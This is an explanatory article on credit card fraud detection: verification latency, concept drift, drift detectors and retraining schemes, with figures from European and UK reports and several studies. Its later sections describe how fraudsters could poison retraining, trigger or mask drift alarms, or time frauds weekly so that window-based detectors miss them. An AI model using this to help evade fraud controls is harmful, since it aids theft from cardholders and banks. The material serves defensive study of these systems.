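# Concept drift adaptation in credit card fraud detection and its exploitation by adversaries

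## How card fraud detection works and where its labels come from

Credit card fraud detection means identifying, among the payments that reach a bank or payment processor, those made by someone other than the cardholder. Banks do this with a fraud detection system, a chain of hand-written rules, a statistical model and human investigators. The model is a classifier that gives each payment a fraud score, an estimate of the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Engineers train the classifier on past payments known to be fraudulent or legitimate, and they have to keep training it because payments change. Customers shop differently from one season to the next, and fraudsters drop methods that have stopped working. This change is called concept drift, and concept drift adaptation means updating the classifier to keep up with it.

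Adapting a classifier by retraining it on recent payments creates a security problem, because criminals designed some of those payments. This allows poisoning, in which an attacker gets misleading examples into the training data to make the next model worse.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud on cards from the European Economic Area at €1.3 billion in 2024, 4% more than the year before. Fraud made up 0.033% of card payments by value and about 0.015% by number. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association of banks and payment firms, puts losses on UK-issued cards at £594.9 million in 2025. Losses barely changed from the year before, but cases rose 11% to 3.78 million. Card issuers stopped a further £1.33 billion of fraud.

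Although the total has stayed flat, the average loss per case on British cards fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, as criminals moved from fewer large frauds to many small ones. More recently, the average loss across all unauthorised fraud has risen. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), unauthorised fraud fell 2% to £343.5 million in the first half of 2026, while cases fell 17% to 1.64 million, so the average loss rose from roughly £177 to £209. These figures include cheques and remote banking, but those two channels together produced fewer than 40,000 cases in all of 2025, so nearly all of the fall in cases must have come from cards. When the EBA (2025) announced the European figures, it said that strong authentication still works but "fraudsters are adapting".

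### From payment request to investigator

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, gives the fullest public account of how the parts fit together. It describes a five-layer system modelled on the one their industrial partner ran in the mid-2010s. Suppose a thief with stolen card details orders a €200 phone from an online shop.

Fraud detection starts at the terminal, which checks the PIN (if the card has a chip and the buyer is present), the number of attempts, whether the card is active, the available balance and the spending limit. For an online order, the terminal queries the card issuer's server, which has a few milliseconds to answer.

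Blocking rules, the next check, are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. They use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. They must be fast, and also very precise, because every false alarm declines a legitimate payment. Real rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give an invented example that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. When a rule fires, it stops the payment but leaves the card active, so a thief can try again elsewhere. The phone comes from a reputable shop with a secure site, so no rule fires and the issuer authorises the payment.

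In this design, the more thorough checks start only after authorisation. The raw record of a payment holds little beyond the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time, and nothing in it makes a €200 phone look odd. The system therefore adds profile features, which summarise the customer's past payments, such as average spending per week or month, the number of payments per day or in the same shop, and the place of the last purchase. With these features, the phone stands out if the cardholder has never spent more than €40 online. Profile features take a lot of computation, so banks often calculate them in advance for each cardholder. The raw fields and profile features together form the feature vector, the list of numbers that all later layers use. In the paper's data it had 51 entries.

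Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from their classifiers' inputs before testing. Otherwise, a classifier could memorise a defrauded card and be credited with detecting later frauds on it, which a real bank would have prevented by blocking the card after the first detection.

Scoring rules, the third layer, also come from investigators, but they use the whole feature vector and attach a score to the payment. The paper's example gives a score of 0.95 when the previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour before. Such rules catch only the methods that investigators already know, they combine only a few features at a time, and two experts will write different ones. The classifier partly makes up for these limits by estimating the probability of fraud from many features together, and it can pick up patterns that no investigator has described. However, nobody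 can correct it by hand. Investigators can add a rule when a new fraud appears or delete one that raises too many false alarms, but engineers have to train the classifier on new labelled data to change it.

A payment with a high enough score becomes an alert and goes to the investigators, the last layer. They see it in a case management tool next to its score, call the cardholder and decide whether it was genuine. If it was fraud, they block the card immediately and usually check its other recent payments too. The thief may well have the goods by then, so the alert only prevents the next purchase.

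Other systems act on the classifier's score while the customer waits. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Ant International, a payment company that serves digital wallets, shopping platforms and small merchants, so its traffic includes more than card payments. The model takes about 47 milliseconds on average, and the whole decision must take no more than 250 milliseconds. The system intervenes on only 0.5% of payments because interventions annoy honest customers.

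### Two kinds of label

An investigator's verdict on an alerted card is called a feedback label. The advantage of feedback labels is that they are recent. Investigators return them during the day, and the bank can retrain the classifier on them the same evening. However, there are few of them. In their experiments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, in agreement with their industrial partner, that investigators can check 100 cards a day, while the payment streams averaged about 160,000 payments a day in one period and 185,000 in the other. Feedback labels also suffer from selection bias, because investigators check the cards that the current classifier ranks as most suspicious, and these differ from ordinary traffic.

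Labels for all other payments come later. Some cardholders find a payment on their statement that they did not make and dispute it. How soon they do so depends on how often they read their statements, and the bank's procedures take further time. The resulting labels are called delayed labels, and the number of days before they are available is the verification latency, δ. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention a month as typical, but use 7 days in most of their experiments and 15 in others.

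Most payments are never disputed. If nobody disputes a payment within the waiting period, the system adds it to the training data as genuine. This rule matters greatly for security because it labels payments that no one has examined. Nearly all of them are genuine, but the rest are frauds that the system missed and that the cardholder either overlooked or will report after the period ends.

The rule that undisputed payments count as legitimate is hard to do without. Investigators could never check 180,000 payments a day, and a training set without the undisputed payments would contain almost no ordinary purchases. The rule also mislabels only a small share of payments. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and one fraud in ten goes unnoticed, then 0.02% of the payments in the training data have the wrong label. But these errors are all frauds that the present system failed to detect, so the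 training data are least reliable for the cases where the next model most needs correcting.

Han and colleagues' figures for payments from April and May 2026 indicate how long the waiting period would have to be. Their count of fraud labels combines fraud that banks reported with fraud chargebacks, which are disputes that end in a reversal of the payment.

| Days since payment | Share of all fraud labels that had arrived | Share of fraud chargebacks that had arrived |
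|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% | 64.1% |
| 60 | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| 90 | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| 120 | 98.3% | 99.4% |

Of the fraud labels that Ant International had received by 26 October 2026, 95% arrived within 95 days and 99% within 135 days. These figures somewhat understate the delay, because the cutoff fell 148 to 208 days after the payments and fraud reported later, or never, is not counted. Card issuers probably have shorter delays, since they hear from their own customers before a dispute reaches a payment company.

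If the 30-day figure is accurate, about 345 of every 1,000 frauds eventually reported would have no fraud label at the end of a 30-day waiting period and would enter the training data as genuine. With a 7-day period, the number would be higher. The bank can correct the labels when the disputes come in, but every model it trains in the meantime has used the wrong ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues leave this out of their formal model, which assumes that all of a day's labels arrive after δ days, though they acknowledge that real disputes may take longer.

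When a system blocks payments, as Ant International's does, those payments get no delayed label because cardholders have nothing to dispute. The bank therefore does not learn from disputes whether it was right to block them.

### Counting success when frauds are rare

Only a tiny share of payments are fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked with two sets of online purchases by European cardholders. In the first, 0.19% of 21,830,330 payments from September 2013 to January 2014 were fraudulent, or roughly one in 500. In the second, 0.24% of 54,764,384 payments from August 2014 to May 2015 were fraudulent, or roughly one in 400. Across all European card payments, in shops as well as online, the rate is about 0.015%, or about one in 6,700.

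This class imbalance makes accuracy a misleading measure, since a classifier that called every payment genuine would be right 99.8% of the time and catch no fraud. It also hampers ordinary training, which minimises the total number of errors, because detecting the rare class barely reduces that total. The two main remedies are to resample the data, either by discarding genuine payments or by duplicating or synthesising frauds, and to weight missed frauds more heavily than false alarms during training. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues discarded genuine payments. Their classifiers are random forests of 100 decision trees that vote, and each tree is trained on all the frauds in the training set and a fresh random sample of equally many genuine payments. They were wary of weighting methods, which tend to produce extra false alarms, because too many false alarms may lead investigators to ignore alerts.

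Since the investigators' time is the scarce resource, the paper measures performance by what they find. Let k be the number of cards that they can check in a day. Card precision, written CPk, is the share of those k cards that turn out to be defrauded:

CPk = (defrauded cards among the k checked) / k

Several frauds on one card count as a single success, because one phone call resolves them all. If fewer than k cards are defrauded in a day, even a perfect system cannot reach a CPk of 1. The normalised version therefore divides CPk by the highest value possible that day, which is 1 if at least k cards were defrauded, and otherwise the number of defrauded cards divided by k.

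In an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, 50 cards are defrauded in a day, and investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the defrauded ones. Card precision (CPk) is therefore 40/100 = 0.4. The highest possible value is 50/100 = 0.5, so the normalised value is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If 200 cards were defrauded that day and the investigators still found 40, the highest possible value would be 1 and both measures would be 0.4, although 160 defrauded cards would go undetected. This is because card precision measures how well the bank uses its investigators' time rather than how much fraud gets through.

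The bank can track card precision (CPk) daily, but it can compute the normalised value only after the verification latency has passed, when it knows how many cards were defrauded on a given day. CPk also rises and falls with the amount of fraud. In the 2014–2015 data, every classifier did well in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards, and badly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A fall in CPk may therefore mean that the model is out of date, or only that there was less fraud.

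Researchers more often report the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. The AUC can rank classifiers quite differently from card precision because it measures ordering across all payments, most of which investigators never check. On the 2014–2015 data, a classifier that used only feedback labels had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.96 for an idealised one that had the true label of every payment from the most recent week. The feedback classifier nevertheless had a higher card precision, 0.32 against 0.30.

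### What changes when payments drift

Write x for the features of a payment and y for its label, fraud or genuine. On any day t the payments follow some joint distribution P_t(x, y), which states how often each combination of features and label occurs. Concept drift means that this distribution changes over time: P_t(x, y) differs from P_u(x, y) for some later day u. The joint distribution splits into two factors,

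P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

where P(x) states how common each sort of payment is, and P(y | x) how likely a payment of that sort is to be fraudulent. A change in P(x) alone is covariate shift. A change in P(y | x) is more serious for a classifier, because P(y | x) is the very quantity that it estimates. (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use "covariate shift" differently, for a form of selection bias in which the choice of payments to label depends on their features and not on whether they are frauds.)

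An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that on an ordinary day there are 10,000 online orders for electronics between €150 and €250, and 20 of them are fraudulent, a rate of 0.2%. In December, total orders triple to 30,000 and fraudulent ones triple to 60. P(x) has changed but the fraud rate has not, so the old classifier's scores are still correct. If instead a gang targets this price range and 200 of the 10,000 orders are fraudulent, the rate rises to 2% and the old scores are ten times too low.

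Dal Pozzolo and colleagues name two sources of drift, customers whose habits change and fraudsters who invent new methods, but these do not correspond one-to-one to changes in P(x) and P(y | x). If genuine orders triple in December while the gang stays at 20 frauds, the fraud rate falls to about 0.07%, so P(y | x) changes even though no fraudster has done anything new. The difference between the two factors matters to a bank because it can observe a change in P(x) at once from the payments themselves, but can detect a change in P(y | x) only through labels, most of which come late.

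British figures show how much card fraud can change within a decade. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to UK Finance, which attributes the long decline to chip technology. Over the same period, cases of remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen details online, by phone or by post, rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, while the average value of a case fell from £300 to £132. Criminals now persuade customers to give up the one-time passcodes that banks introduced as a safeguard. These statistics count only frauds that ended in a loss, so changes in them can reflect how much fraud banks stopped as well as changes in criminals' tactics.

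Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the true labels of the latest 7 days of payments and another on the true labels of an 8-day period a week further back. Card precision was 0.30 with the fresh data and 0.25 with the older data in 2014–2015, and 0.25 and 0.21 in 2013. The main difference between the two training sets was how recent the payments were, so a one-week delay caused the bank's investigators to miss about a sixth of the defrauded cards they would otherwise have found.

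### The update loop

Labels and drift together force a bank into a cycle called the update loop. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a simplified daily version, which runs as follows.

1. During day t, the classifier from the evening before scores the payments of the day.
2. The highest-scoring payments become alerts. Investigators call the cardholders, block the defrauded cards and return feedback labels for the recent payments on every card they have checked.
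3. Disputes arrive for payments from earlier days. For the payments of day t − δ the waiting period ends, and the system labels each undisputed one as genuine.
4. The bank trains a new classifier on the recent feedback labels and the delayed labels. It may do this every evening, or only when a statistical test signals that the payments or the classifier's errors have changed.
5. The new classifier scores the payments of day t + 1, and its scores determine which cards the investigators check next.

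An outsider with no access to the bank's computers can still influence this cycle, most directly by making payments. Anyone with a card, their own or a stolen one, can do this, and the payments go into both the profile features and the training data. A fraudster who makes small routine purchases for a few weeks raises the averages against which the system will compare a later, larger purchase. Han and colleagues have annotated cases of this at Ant International, where it is called account warming.

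Labels are harder to manipulate because fraudsters cannot write them directly, but they can affect whether anyone complains. A cardholder who skims the statement may miss small charges, and a criminal who opens an account in someone else's name, or takes over an existing one, may be the only person who receives the statements. UK Finance put losses from these two kinds of account fraud at £54.0 million in 2025. Cardholders can also cause genuine payments to be labelled as fraud by disputing purchases they made themselves.

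If a bank retrains its model only when a test detects drift, fraudsters can target the test too. Their transactions are part of the data it monitors, so they may be able to change their behavior slowly enough to avoid triggering it, or to trigger it when they choose.

Payments that the system blocked and frauds that nobody noticed lack a true label. A fraudster learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, because the shop either accepts the card or refuses it. The bank may wait three months to learn that a payment it accepted was fraudulent, and a blocked payment never leads to a dispute that would show whether it was fraud.

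## Detecting change in card transactions

A bank can look for change in the payments, which it sees immediately, or in the classifier's mistakes, most of which it discovers late. Fraudsters could exploit gaps in both kinds of evidence.

### Comparing one day with another

A payment has dozens of features, and a change may appear only in a combination of them, such as larger contactless payments in restaurants. Comparing averages one feature at a time would miss such a change, but a classifier trained to tell two periods apart can detect it. The more accurately it separates the periods, the more they differ.

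Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, applied this idea to face-to-face payments with Belgian credit cards from 1 March to 31 May 2015, 92 days in all. For each pair of days they took 20,000 payments from each day and trained a random forest to work out which day a payment came from. The features described the cardholder (age, gender, bank), the payment (amount, PIN or contactless, and some confidential fields) and the terminal (country, type of merchant). They then tested the forest on 5,000 payments from each day and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

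MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of payments from each day that the forest assigned correctly, and FP and FN are the numbers of mistakes in each direction. Guessing scores about 0 and a perfect forest scores 1. A forest that places 4,000 of the 5,000 payments from each day correctly scores (16 million − 1 million) / 25 million = 0.6.

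The 92 days make 4,186 pairs, and the scores for all of them form a table of distances between days. Lucas and colleagues then grouped the days by repeatedly merging the groups that lay closest together, and settled on four groups:

- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays
- weekdays in the Easter school holidays

The procedure had no access to a calendar, but its grouping of days matched the calendar almost exactly. It placed 30 April and 13 May, the eves of Labour Day and Ascension Day, with the Fridays and Saturdays.

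Knowing the type of day helped only a little in catching fraud. Lucas and colleagues added each day's type to a fraud classifier's inputs, trained it on seven days of data, left a seven-day gap for labels to arrive, and tested it on the next seven days. Over five rounds, the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier catches more fraud with fewer false alarms, rose from 0.199 to 0.204. It fell in two of the five test weeks, including a drop from 0.190 to 0.175 in one. The average gain is too small to distinguish from chance with only five test weeks, and Lucas and colleagues warn that it might vanish if the classifier had richer inputs such as profile features.

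The clusters are more useful as a warning about drift detectors. Most of the change the forests detected followed the weekly calendar, so a bank that retrained whenever two days differed would retrain every Saturday. The distances also reflect almost nothing about fraud. At the European average fraud rate of 0.015%, a sample of 20,000 card payments would contain about three fraudulent ones, too few for a forest to tell two days apart.

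### Updating on a schedule or on a signal

Models can be retrained at fixed intervals, which researchers call the passive approach, or only when a detector signals a change, which they call the active approach. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reports that active methods save memory and computing time, while passive ones cope well with slow change but are time-consuming. The nightly cycle that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe is passive.

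Retraining only when a detector signals change does not always save resources, because the detector also has to run. Drawing on experience with online shopping fraud at Microsoft, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) write in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* that detecting rapid change often takes so much computation that the revenue gained might not justify it. As a compromise, they give the classifier recent fraud rates as inputs, so that its scores change with the fraud between retrainings.

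Khan and Sadaoui classify detectors by what they monitor. Some track the classifier's errors, which measures performance directly but requires labels. Others compare the distribution of features over time, which works without labels but produces more false alarms.

### A detector that counts errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, is among the best-known detectors that track errors, and many later ones modify it. It borrows from quality control in factories, where an inspector stops the line when the share of defective parts rises further than chance would explain. Here the defects are wrong predictions. After i labelled payments, let p_i be the share that the classifier got wrong. If the true error rate is steady, p_i has a standard deviation of

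s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

which shrinks as labels accumulate. The method records the values p_min and s_min at the moment when p_i + s_i is lowest, and from then on compares new values with them:

- warning, when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift, when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

At the warning level, the system starts storing payments. At the drift level, it trains a new classifier on the stored payments and restarts its count.

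A hypothetical bank processes 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent. Its classifier flags 240 payments, of which 120 are frauds. It makes 200 errors (120 false alarms and 80 missed frauds), so its error rate p is 0.002, with a standard deviation s of about 0.00014. If p + s has never been lower, the warning level (p + 2s) is 0.00228 and the drift level (p + 3s) is 0.00242. Overnight, the fraudsters switch to a method that the classifier cannot recognise. It misses all 200 frauds and still raises 120 false alarms, for a total of 320 errors per 100,000 payments. If every label were available immediately, p + s would pass the warning level after about 14,000 payments and the drift level after about 32,000, less than eight hours into the day.

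Even with instant labels, rare fraud causes two problems in this example. The roughly 18,000 payments stored between warning and drift contain fewer than 40 frauds, which is little data for training a new classifier. Worse, a classifier that flagged nothing would make 200 errors per 100,000 payments, the same as the original one. If the bank replaced its failing model with this useless one, the error rate would return to its old level and the detector would register a recovery.

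Khan and Sadaoui describe a variant, the Early Drift Detection Method, which tracks the distance between errors instead of their frequency. In the example, the average distance would drop from 500 payments to about 310. The variant suits gradual change better, but noise sets it off more easily.

### The effect of late labels

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out that most methods for adapting to drift assume each label arrives right after its prediction. Most labels for card payments arrive later. Suppose the invented bank waits 30 days for disputes before it settles a payment's label. The detector then signals the change 30 days and eight hours after it happened. In those 30 days the classifier misses all 6,000 frauds, instead of the 2,400 it would have missed at its old hit rate. The new classifier also trains on month-old payments, and the gang may have changed its tactics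 by then.

*What Changed?* (2026) reports an experiment in which label delay added directly to detection time. The detector picked up a change in P(y | x) after 1,300 samples with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels delayed by 1,000 samples, and 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. The delays did not affect detection of changes in the features alone, which needs no labels.

In this benign case, the detector is late but otherwise right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) states that this holds only if neither the delay nor the choice of which payments get labels depends on the model or the label. Card payments break both parts of the condition. A payment is labelled fraudulent when it is disputed and genuine when enough time passes without a dispute, so the delay depends on the label. If only 65.5% of the invented bank's fraud labels had arrived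 after 30 days, as at Ant International, missed frauds that were still unreported would count as correct predictions. The measured error rate would rise from 0.17% to 0.25% instead of from 0.20% to 0.32%, and the detector would need about 55,000 payments to signal drift instead of 32,000.

Feedback labels cover only payments that the classifier flagged. In the example, they would show a large change at once, because the share of false alarms among alerts would jump from half to all. But they would show the same change if the gang had stopped committing fraud. If the gang had kept using its old method and added the new one, feedback labels would show no change, because the alerts would look the same as before.

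Incomplete labels can still reveal changes in the fraud rate. Mao and colleagues plotted the rate their system computed at the time, when many disputes were outstanding, against the final rate they calculated later. The two curves followed the same trend. A bank can therefore detect a rise in fraud from early disputes, provided that cardholders keep reporting at the usual pace. That assumption is less reliable when a gang prefers small charges, which people are slower to notice.

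### Monitoring without labels

Because fraud labels arrive late, banks also monitor the features and the scores. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) adapted control charts from factory inspection for this purpose, so that a company can check very large datasets at regular intervals while limiting false alarms.

A common measure in the financial industry is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts payments into bins, for example by amount, and compares the share e_b of payments in each bin b in a reference period with the share a_b now:

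PSI = Σ_b (a_b − e_b) × ln(a_b / e_b)

As a rule of thumb, a population stability index above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. If the share of payments over €100 doubles from 20% to 40%, the index calculated with two bins is 0.196, just below that threshold.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much label-free measures can detect. It used 590,540 real online shopping transactions over 182 days from IEEE-CIS, a public competition dataset. About 3.5% were fraudulent, many times the rate in a bank's card traffic. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days, then monitored the next five 30-day windows with three such measures: shifts in the classifier's scores, shifts in 52 features, and the classifier's uncertainty. These fed into a combined score between 0 and 1 for how far the available evidence still justified relying on the model.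 Half of the combined score's weight depended on the number and age of the labels that had arrived, so it fell over time even when nothing changed.

In one run, Solozobov left the data unchanged. In another, he relabelled a growing share of the frauds as genuine without changing the features. For comparison, he also computed a score that used the classifier's true performance.

| Window | Fraud rate, original labels | Fraud rate, flipped labels | Label-free score, both runs | Score using labels, original | Score using labels, flipped |
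|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.751 | 0.524 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0.607 | 0.408 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.573 | 0.355 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.456 | 0.256 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.294 | 0.167 | 0.008 |

The observed fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2% and the classifier became almost useless, but in all five windows the label-free score was the same as in the untouched run, and the change raised no alarm. The score fell below 0.5, Solozobov's threshold for insufficient evidence, in the last two windows of both runs because the labels had aged.

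The label-free score had missed a change that ruined the model, but in a further run it reacted to a harmless one. Solozobov added random noise to three features and kept the labels, and the score differed from that of the untouched run in every window. In the first window, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the precision of the alerts with the share of frauds caught, was practically unchanged at 0.179, against 0.178 in the untouched run.

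The lack of alarms in the flipped-label run was certain in advance, because a measure that ignores labels cannot respond to a change in labels alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the general reason. Let T(x) be any quantity computed from the features, including the classifier's score, which is a fixed function of x. The probability that T falls in a given range is the total of P(x) over all x for which T(x) lies in that range, so it does not depend on P(y | x). If P(x) stays the same, so does everything a label-free monitor can measure, however much the fraud rate changes among payments with the same features.

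That study repeated the test on 1.37 million consumer loans from 2008 to 2018. Flipping up to a quarter of the labels did not change any of the four label-free measures. Ordinary economic change, however, pushed the index for the features above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and all four measures exceeded their limits from 2012 onwards. The test was harsh because the model had never been updated, but measures that stay over their limits for seven years are of little use as alarms.

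One suggested remedy is to compare the predictions of several models, on the theory that they will start to disagree when fraud changes. Solozobov considers this the most promising way to detect fraud that imitates genuine payments. However, the models compute their predictions from the same features. Unless the bank has retrained one of them on newer labels, their disagreement is also a function T(x) of those features, and the same argument applies.

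Fraudsters hardly need to keep the features of their payments constant to avoid triggering a drift alarm, because fraud is too small a share of card traffic. Suppose frauds make up 0.2% of payments and all of them move from below €100 to above it. The share of payments over €100 rises from 20% to 20.2%, and the population stability index is 0.000025, about 8,000 times below the usual alarm level. The normal change in spending on a Saturday would move the index far more. Monitoring the features of all traffic can therefore show changes in customer behaviour, but it reveals very little about fraud.

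### Drift that a detector cannot register

Many detectors compare a reference window of past data with a window of recent data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes such a comparison can never reveal. Pick any set of payments, say online purchases over €200, and let f(t) be the probability that a payment at time t belongs to it. In the idealised case of unlimited data, a detector that compares windows W₁ and W₂ raises no alarm if and only if

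average of f over W₁ = average of f over W₂

for every set of payments and for every pair of windows that it compares. The result does not depend on the statistical test. A detector with a perfect test still misses the change if its windows average the change away.

What slips through depends on how the detector chooses its windows:

- With two adjacent sliding windows of length l, it misses any pattern that repeats with period l.
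- With a fixed reference window, it misses patterns of period l whose average equals the average in the reference period.
- With a reference window that keeps growing, a change can escape only within the initial reference period. After that the distribution must stay constant at the average of that period.

A bank that detects change by comparing each seven days with the seven before will miss a surge that repeats every week. A gang that makes 70 fraudulent payments a week can make them all on Sunday night, when few investigators are working, and any seven consecutive days will still contain 70 frauds, just as if the payments were spread evenly. The start of the fraud is harder to hide, because the gang's first week differs from the week before, and the comparison will show this if the bank has enough labelled data.

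Lengthening the windows to a week still makes sense, because it removes the calendar effects that Lucas and colleagues found. Hinder and colleagues demonstrate this with pressure readings from a water supply network, where one-day windows flagged weekends and one-week windows mainly flagged the leak they were looking for. But a bank that tunes its detector to ignore the weekly rhythm of shopping also lets fraudsters avoid detection by following that rhythm. Combining detectors with different windows makes this harder, because a pattern must then escape all of them.

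Hinder and colleagues also built such streams from synthetic data, with 1,000 samples each, and ran 500 repetitions of every setup. With one exception, the results matched the theory: the test found no significant change in the streams designed to evade it and reliably found the change in the others. They caution that these patterns may be numerically unstable. None of the data came from card payments, where a fraudster controls a fraction of a percent of the stream and would be trying to shape its statistics amid the noise of other customers' transactions.

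### False drift that triggers an update

An attacker may also want to trigger the drift detector, because imitating drift lets them choose when the model changes and, in part, what it learns. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studies this threat and distinguishes two forms of it.

In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts individual examples with wrong labels or altered features. These interfere with adaptation to a real change, either by making the old pattern appear still valid or by adding noise that the model overfits, but they do not set off a false alarm. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker inserts a group of similar examples that form a coherent but false pattern. Such a group can trigger an update when nothing has changed. If it imitates the old pattern, it can also mask a real change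 and prevent a needed update. Outlier filters are likely to miss it because each example has many similar neighbours.

To compare detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a measure called the relative loss of robustness. With M₀ the accuracy of the classifier on a clean stream and M_l its accuracy at poisoning level l,

RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

and the overall value averages this over all levels. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 90% to 63% has lost 0.3. By this formula low values are good. The published results rank high values as best, however, so the printed figures probably express accuracy kept, not accuracy lost.

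One study compared five established drift detectors, including the Early Drift Detection Method, with a new one, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct incoming data and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, the network limits the weight of examples with extreme errors and switches off inputs that look corrupted. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of decision tree on 12 data streams. The attacks either flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random or added 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each.

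Korycki and Krawczyk's detector scored an average of 0.82 over the 12 streams under label flips, against 0.66 for the best of the others. Under false patterns, the scores were 0.75 and 0.46. They write that with enough false patterns, the classifiers relying on established detectors did worse than random guessing. This took little data, since 100 patterns of 250 examples each total 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest.

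None of the streams in these experiments contained card payments. Six were synthetic, and the others came from fields such as particle physics, protein structure and network intrusion. The attackers could also attach any label they liked, which card fraudsters cannot do. In a stream of 160,000 payments a day, flipping 5% of labels would mean changing the labels on 8,000 payments daily. A gang could easily make a cluster of 250 similar payments, so the false patterns are the more realistic of the two threats.

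Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poisoned examples usually form only a small portion of a stream, while real drift grows over time. But a new type of card fraud also starts as a small group of unusual payments, and it may never grow beyond a fraction of a percent of the stream. A robust detector trained to play down such groups could discard the examples the classifier should learn from. Korycki and Krawczyk recognise the general danger and insist that robustness must not stop a system from adapting, but their tests do not include a rare class produced by criminals.

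### Systems that update on a fixed schedule

If a bank retrains its model every night, an attacker cannot bring an update forward with false drift or delay one with a pattern that averages out over a week. Nightly retraining also works when no detector picks up the drift, because labels for a new kind of fraud enter the training data as they arrive. This is an advantage because detectors are weak on rare events with late labels.

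Nightly retraining lets an attacker influence the model without triggering a drift detector. If retraining waits for a drift signal, a false pattern must be large enough to cross a threshold before it affects the model. With nightly retraining, every payment that gets a label enters the next training set, however few others resemble it. An attacker can therefore work slowly, with amounts that no test would register, and count on an update every night. Scheduled retraining also raises no alarm if the new model is worse than the old one. A bank that stops using the detector as a trigger still needs to check each new model before deployment, and a check that relies on recent labels must wait for them to arrive.

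## Retraining on recent transactions

Whenever a bank retrains its classifier, it has to choose which payments to train on. The most recent payments are the most similar to tomorrow's, but they contain little fraud. The 2014–2015 data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues contain about 440 frauds a day, so a classifier trained on a single day would have to learn every current method of fraud from those frauds alone. Three months of payments would supply about 40,000 frauds, but many would involve methods that gangs had since dropped.

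### Sliding windows and daily models

The simplest compromise is a sliding window. Every evening the bank replaces its classifier with a new one trained on the labelled payments from a fixed number of recent days. Suppose delayed labels take seven days to arrive (δ = 7) and the bank uses eight days of them. On the evening of day 100, the labels for day 93 have just arrived, so the window covers days 86 to 93. The next evening it covers days 87 to 94. Payments from day 86 go from full weight to none, so if a gang was active only on that day, the new classifier has no examples of its fraud.

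The length of the window can also be adapted to the data, and *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) describes a method that does this. It also describes FLORA4, a 1996 system that regularly trained new classifiers on recent data but stored the ones that performed badly in case they became useful later.

Engineers can also weight each payment by its age instead of cutting the data off at a fixed day. With a half-life of h days, a payment that is a days old gets the weight

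w = 2^(−a/h)

If the half-life is seven days, a payment counts half as much after one week, a quarter after two and a sixteenth after four. All past days together weigh as much as about 10.6 fresh days, so the classifier learns from roughly as much data as with an eleven-day window. A fraud from eight weeks ago still has some influence, but only 1/256 as much as one from today. Lucas and Jurgovsky mention a fraud detection method that applies this idea to a network of cardholders and merchants, where each link weakens exponentially as its payments age.

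Other methods in their survey give more weight to old payments that resemble current ones, whatever their age. This helps when customers' habits change, because it makes the old mix of payments, P(x), look like the new one. It cannot help when fraudsters move into a type of payment that used to be safe, because the old examples of that type are still labeled "genuine".

In an ensemble with one model per day, the bank keeps eight models, each trained on one day of delayed labels, and averages their scores. Every evening it trains a model on the newest labelled day and deletes the oldest one. The ensemble adapts gradually because only one of its eight models changes each evening. Suppose a gang starts a new method on day 93, and a model gives such payments a score of 0.9 if its training day contained them and 0.1 if not. On day 101, the average is (0.9 + 7 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.2. It takes three more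 days of the gang's activity to reach 0.5. After the gang stops, the score falls just as slowly, by 0.1 a day. A single forest trained on the whole window can react sooner, because some of its branches can isolate the gang's payments as long as few genuine payments look like them.

### Separate classifiers for feedback and delayed labels

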